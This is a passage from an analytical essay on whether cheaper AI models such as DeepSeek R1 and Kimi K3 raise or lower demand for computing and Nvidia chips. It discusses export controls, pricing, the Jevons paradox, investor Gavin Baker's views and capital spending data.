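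Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, since a shortage of chips limits both ordinary training and how much a lab can copy. Anthropic has long supported the controls and competes with the labs it accused, but its argument is sound, if incomplete. Mowshowitz wrote in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* that DeepSeek's methods would have given better results with more computing power. Labs with more chips can therefore get more from the same methods, while a lab that relies on copying has to wait for someone else to build the next model.

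R1 was also a poor test of the controls. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang pointed out in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss* that effective restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. Until then, Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* took the opposite view, arguing that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek's engineers towards more efficient training and that other Chinese companies were sure to follow. That is a drawback of the controls, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs would have done worse with unlimited chips.

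Baker's argument better supports protecting access to models as well as chips. The September 2026 advisory took that approach. According to Blackwood, the agencies advised American companies that were confident an account was malicious to quietly give it worse answers instead of blocking it.

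## Whether cheaper models raise or lower demand for computing

Baker's most important point about R1 was that it cost 93% less to use through DeepSeek's API than o1 did through OpenAI's. A price difference that large could lower demand for chips if companies need far fewer to do the same work, or raise it if customers find so many new uses for cheaper models that companies need more.

### R1's price and R1's cost

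In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, according to *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At those prices R1 was about 96% cheaper, so Baker had understated the gap.

Part of that gap may have been OpenAI's profit rather than the cost of computing. Suppose OpenAI had a gross margin of 80% on o1, keeping that share of the price after paying to run the model. Running o1 would then have cost $12 per million tokens. If DeepSeek sold R1 at cost, R1 would have been 82% cheaper to run than o1, not 96%. OpenAI did not publish its margin on o1, but 80% is plausible for a leading lab. *Kimi*, a 2026 article from the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic earned a higher margin than that on its API.

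investingLive, a financial news site, wrote during the sell-off that R1 used about 3% as much computing as o1. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing o1 needed, and 3% is close to the ratio of the two prices, so the site had probably mistaken one for the other.

Some of the saving certainly came from more efficient engineering. Like V3, R1 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and its attention design cuts memory use to between 5% and 13% of what earlier methods needed, according to Bain & Company's *DeepSeek a game changer in AI efficiency*. Nobody outside the two companies could say how much of the discount came from engineering and how much from thinner profits. The answer makes a large difference to chip demand. If DeepSeek simply accepted less profit, each answer would take as many chips as before, and any growth in use would require more of them. If each answer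 took less computing, use would have to grow a great deal just to keep chip demand level.

### When efficiency raises consumption

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. When using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it, economists call this the Jevons paradox. It occurs only if demand responds strongly enough to price.

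Economists measure that response as the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by about 1.2%. Suppose the computing needed for each answer falls by 93%, to 0.07 of its old level, and the price falls with it. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then, as multiples of the old levels:

answers bought = 0.07^(−elasticity)

total computing = 0.07 × answers bought

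| Elasticity | Answers bought | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.4 times as many | 41% less |
| 1.0 | 14.3 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 24.3 times as many | 70% more |

Use grows greatly in every row, but total computing falls in the first. A boom in AI use would therefore not by itself prove the paradox. The example also assumes that the whole price cut comes from efficiency. If it came entirely from lower profits, total computing would rise 8.4-fold even at an elasticity of 0.8.

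Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known use of the idea on 27 January. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on X, predicting that AI use would skyrocket as AI became more efficient and accessible. Microsoft sells computing to other companies and was spending heavily on data centres, so he had an obvious reason to hope he was right. His prediction about use was also easier to defend than one about demand for chips, since use can skyrocket while demand for chips shrinks.

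Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but thought the analogy was a weak argument for it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total consumption, because the extra use cancels only part of the saving. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money, although more efficient use of water has often increased consumption. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI in January 2025, and an elasticity measured from small price changes might not hold for a 93% cut.

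### What Baker thought, and when

The press accounts of Baker's January post quote him on R1's price but not on total demand for chips, and none quotes him using the word "Jevons". If anything, his remark that people could run R1 on a workstation would have worried Nvidia's shareholders, because running a model at home does not require a data centre.

Baker described his thinking more fully in 2026 on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*. According to The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, he read the R1 paper before the sell-off, thought it might be bad for AI shares and "took action". He did not say what he bought or sold. By 27 January, he said, it was "super clear" that R1 would raise demand for computing more than anything before it. Prices in Amazon's Asian cloud regions had already doubled and GPUs were getting harder to find. Two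 or three days later, rental prices in America began to rise too.

He also noted that reasoning models use a lot of computing to write out their working. If such a model writes 15 times as many tokens as a conventional chatbot, and each token costs 93% less, the answer costs about the same as before. Cheaper tokens can raise demand for computing by making longer reasoning affordable, even if nobody asks more questions. This applies to people who had been using conventional chatbots and could now get a reasoning model for free. It doesn't apply to the much smaller number who had been using o1, which, like R1, is a reasoning model.

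Baker was speaking more than a year later, when buying AI shares during the sell-off had clearly been profitable. He says nothing about Asian rental prices in the January press accounts, so they can't confirm that he had changed his mind by the 27th. His admission that he first read the paper as bad news makes the story more believable, since an investor trying to make his record look better would more likely have left it out.

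### The case against Nvidia

In his essay on Nvidia, Emanuel argued that the company's share price was vulnerable even if demand for computing did not fall. Investors had assumed that Nvidia would keep its near-monopoly on AI chips and its very high profit margins, and Emanuel argued that both were under threat. Nvidia's biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, were designing their own chips. Start-ups were building faster hardware for inference, and new software was making it easier to move work off Nvidia's products. DeepSeek's efficiency added the possibility that customers would need fewer chips than investors expected.

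The Effective Altruism Forum essay *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* argues that cheaper AI would probably raise total demand for computing but might also reduce Nvidia's profit on each chip. Shareholders could then lose money even as the market grew, so proving that the Jevons paradox held would not have shown that the sell-off was a mistake.

Other bears did expect demand to disappoint. investingLive agreed with Baker that the cost of running R1 mattered more than how DeepSeek had trained it, but was pessimistic about chipmakers. Its writer thought lower costs would create only a limited number of new uses, and remarked, "I don't need AI in my toaster". Bain & Company included one scenario in which spending on infrastructure for inference fell by 30% to 50%, and another in which cheaper AI led to much more use.

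In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025), Mowshowitz argued that anyone expecting demand for computing to fall would have to believe that AI was close to the limit of how good it could get, that extra computing would add little, and that people had a more or less fixed set of uses for AI. He rejected all three beliefs and thought that even if progress stopped at R1, the world would want far more Nvidia chips to run it. He also disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia shares that day.

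The bears' remaining argument was that inference might move to personal devices. DeepSeek's small distilled models already ran on ordinary computers, and if later ones were good enough for most people, much of the planned spending on data centres would be wasted. This would move computing from Nvidia's most profitable customers to the makers of phones and laptops, without reducing the total amount. But data centres have a strong advantage because they can share each chip among many users, while a laptop's chip sits idle most of the day. The best models have also grown. In July 2026, an industry figure quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* said nobody was running the leading open models on their own devices.

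### Rents, spending and shortages after January 2025

Rental prices are the quickest test of demand, because a cloud company can change them within days, while a chip factory takes years to build. According to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 "exploded" after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and that R1 brought no slowdown. Baker remembered the American increase starting about a month later, a few days after the sell-off, but in both accounts prices rose, although the bears' argument implied that they should fall. One likely reason is that DeepSeek had published its models for anyone to download, and companies that wanted to run them needed chips with a lot of memory.

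The early price rise is good evidence against an immediate collapse in demand. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a rush to try a famous new model could push up prices for a few months whatever the elasticity of demand.

The large technology companies did not cut their spending either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital expenditure of about $52 billion in 2024. On 4 February 2025, eight days after the sell-off, it told investors to expect about $75 billion that year, and it spent about $91 billion. In February 2026 it forecast between $175 billion and $185 billion for that year.

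Even that did not end the shortage of computing. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated the world's inference capacity and found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Baker guessed on the podcast that Anthropic, with annual revenue running at about $50 billion, might have been earning $100 billion to $200 billion with all the computing it wanted. That was an investor's rough estimate, but it fits Sevilla's analysis.

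None of this shows that efficiency caused the spending. Companies had planned much of it before R1 was released, and Trump announced Stargate almost a week before the sell-off. Growing confidence in AI could explain both the spending and the efficiency gains, since it gives companies reason to buy chips and to hire researchers who make better use of them. Spending might have risen even faster if models had stayed expensive to run. Mowshowitz argued that Nvidia would have sold every chip it could make anyway, given how it set its prices. If so, its sales in 2025 mostly reflected how many chips its suppliers could produce. To isolate the effect of efficiency, an economist would need to compare otherwise similar markets in which the price of AI fell by different amounts, and no such comparison exists for R1.

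Epoch AI, looking at a longer period, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training had been falling about threefold a year, yet spending on computing for AI had risen more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era. It saw this as directly contradicting the idea that efficiency reduces spending. The data show that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but something else may have driven the increase.

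Epoch AI's explanation of how efficiency could raise spending is more persuasive than the trend by itself. When a lab learns to train more efficiently, a very large training run produces a better model, so the lab has more reason to pay for one. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to keep working at larger scales, which would encourage labs to train bigger models instead of saving the money. It contrasted them with distillation, which mostly gives more developers access to abilities that already exist. Cheaper AI also becomes a better substitute for other things companies pay for, above all human labour. American employers spend about 60% of GDP on labour, while spending on all computing hardware came to about 0.6%. If AI could do most jobs, spending on computing could grow about a hundredfold before it matched what employers now pay their workers.

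The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but that share shrank after the dot-com crash, even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggested that the market had become saturated, since someone who owns a good phone gains little from a second one. It accepted that the same could happen to AI if progress stalled at the level of chatbots. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI was still far from saturation, but it can't show how much demand there would be at that point.

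### Baker on Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI caused a similar but smaller alarm with Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia's shares fell again, and investors worried about a repeat of the DeepSeek episode, according to TechNews' *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026). Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) called the concern about Nvidia misguided. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and running its most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars.

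This time Baker made his view of chip demand public within days. Techmeme's *Models like Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, and Muse 1.1* quotes his post on X, which said Kimi K3 might be an important inflection point, "potentially negative for Anthropic and OpenAI" but good for almost every other company. Wing quotes his reasoning at greater length. Baker argued that if two or three labs dominated AI and kept 90% of what customers paid for inference, everyone else in the industry would suffer. Competition that forced down those profit margins would help chipmakers, power suppliers, cloud companies and even software firms.

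This argument differs from the Jevons paradox and is in one way safer. When a lab cuts its price by accepting less profit, each answer still takes the same amount of computing, so any increase in use raises the total. Kimi K3 fits that description better than R1 did, because it was not especially cheap. According to *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a Substack essay, K3 was priced close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but was slower and weaker at tasks requiring a lot of logical reasoning. Baker acknowledged that K3 was not quite at the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic sold much more than access to a model.

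His argument is weaker on where the money for chips comes from. The leading labs and their investors pay for a large share of new data centres because they expect high profits from them. Others on X accepted Baker's premise but drew the opposite conclusion, that thinner margins would reduce capital expenditure and the valuations of projects already under way. Baker's conclusion holds only if cloud companies, and businesses running open models, buy enough chips to replace whatever the labs stop buying. Early evidence supported him. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Export controls made that shortage worse than an American company's would have been, but analysts also expected global demand for computing to keep rising, according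 to Liu (2026) in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*.

Baker did see another danger for AI shares, which was a bubble. He said on the podcast that every comparable technology in the past had produced one, in which supply got ahead of demand and prices crashed. The fear in January 2025 had been that efficient models would make the chips unnecessary. He took comfort that companies were still paying for most of the construction out of their operating cash flows, not with debt as in 2000.
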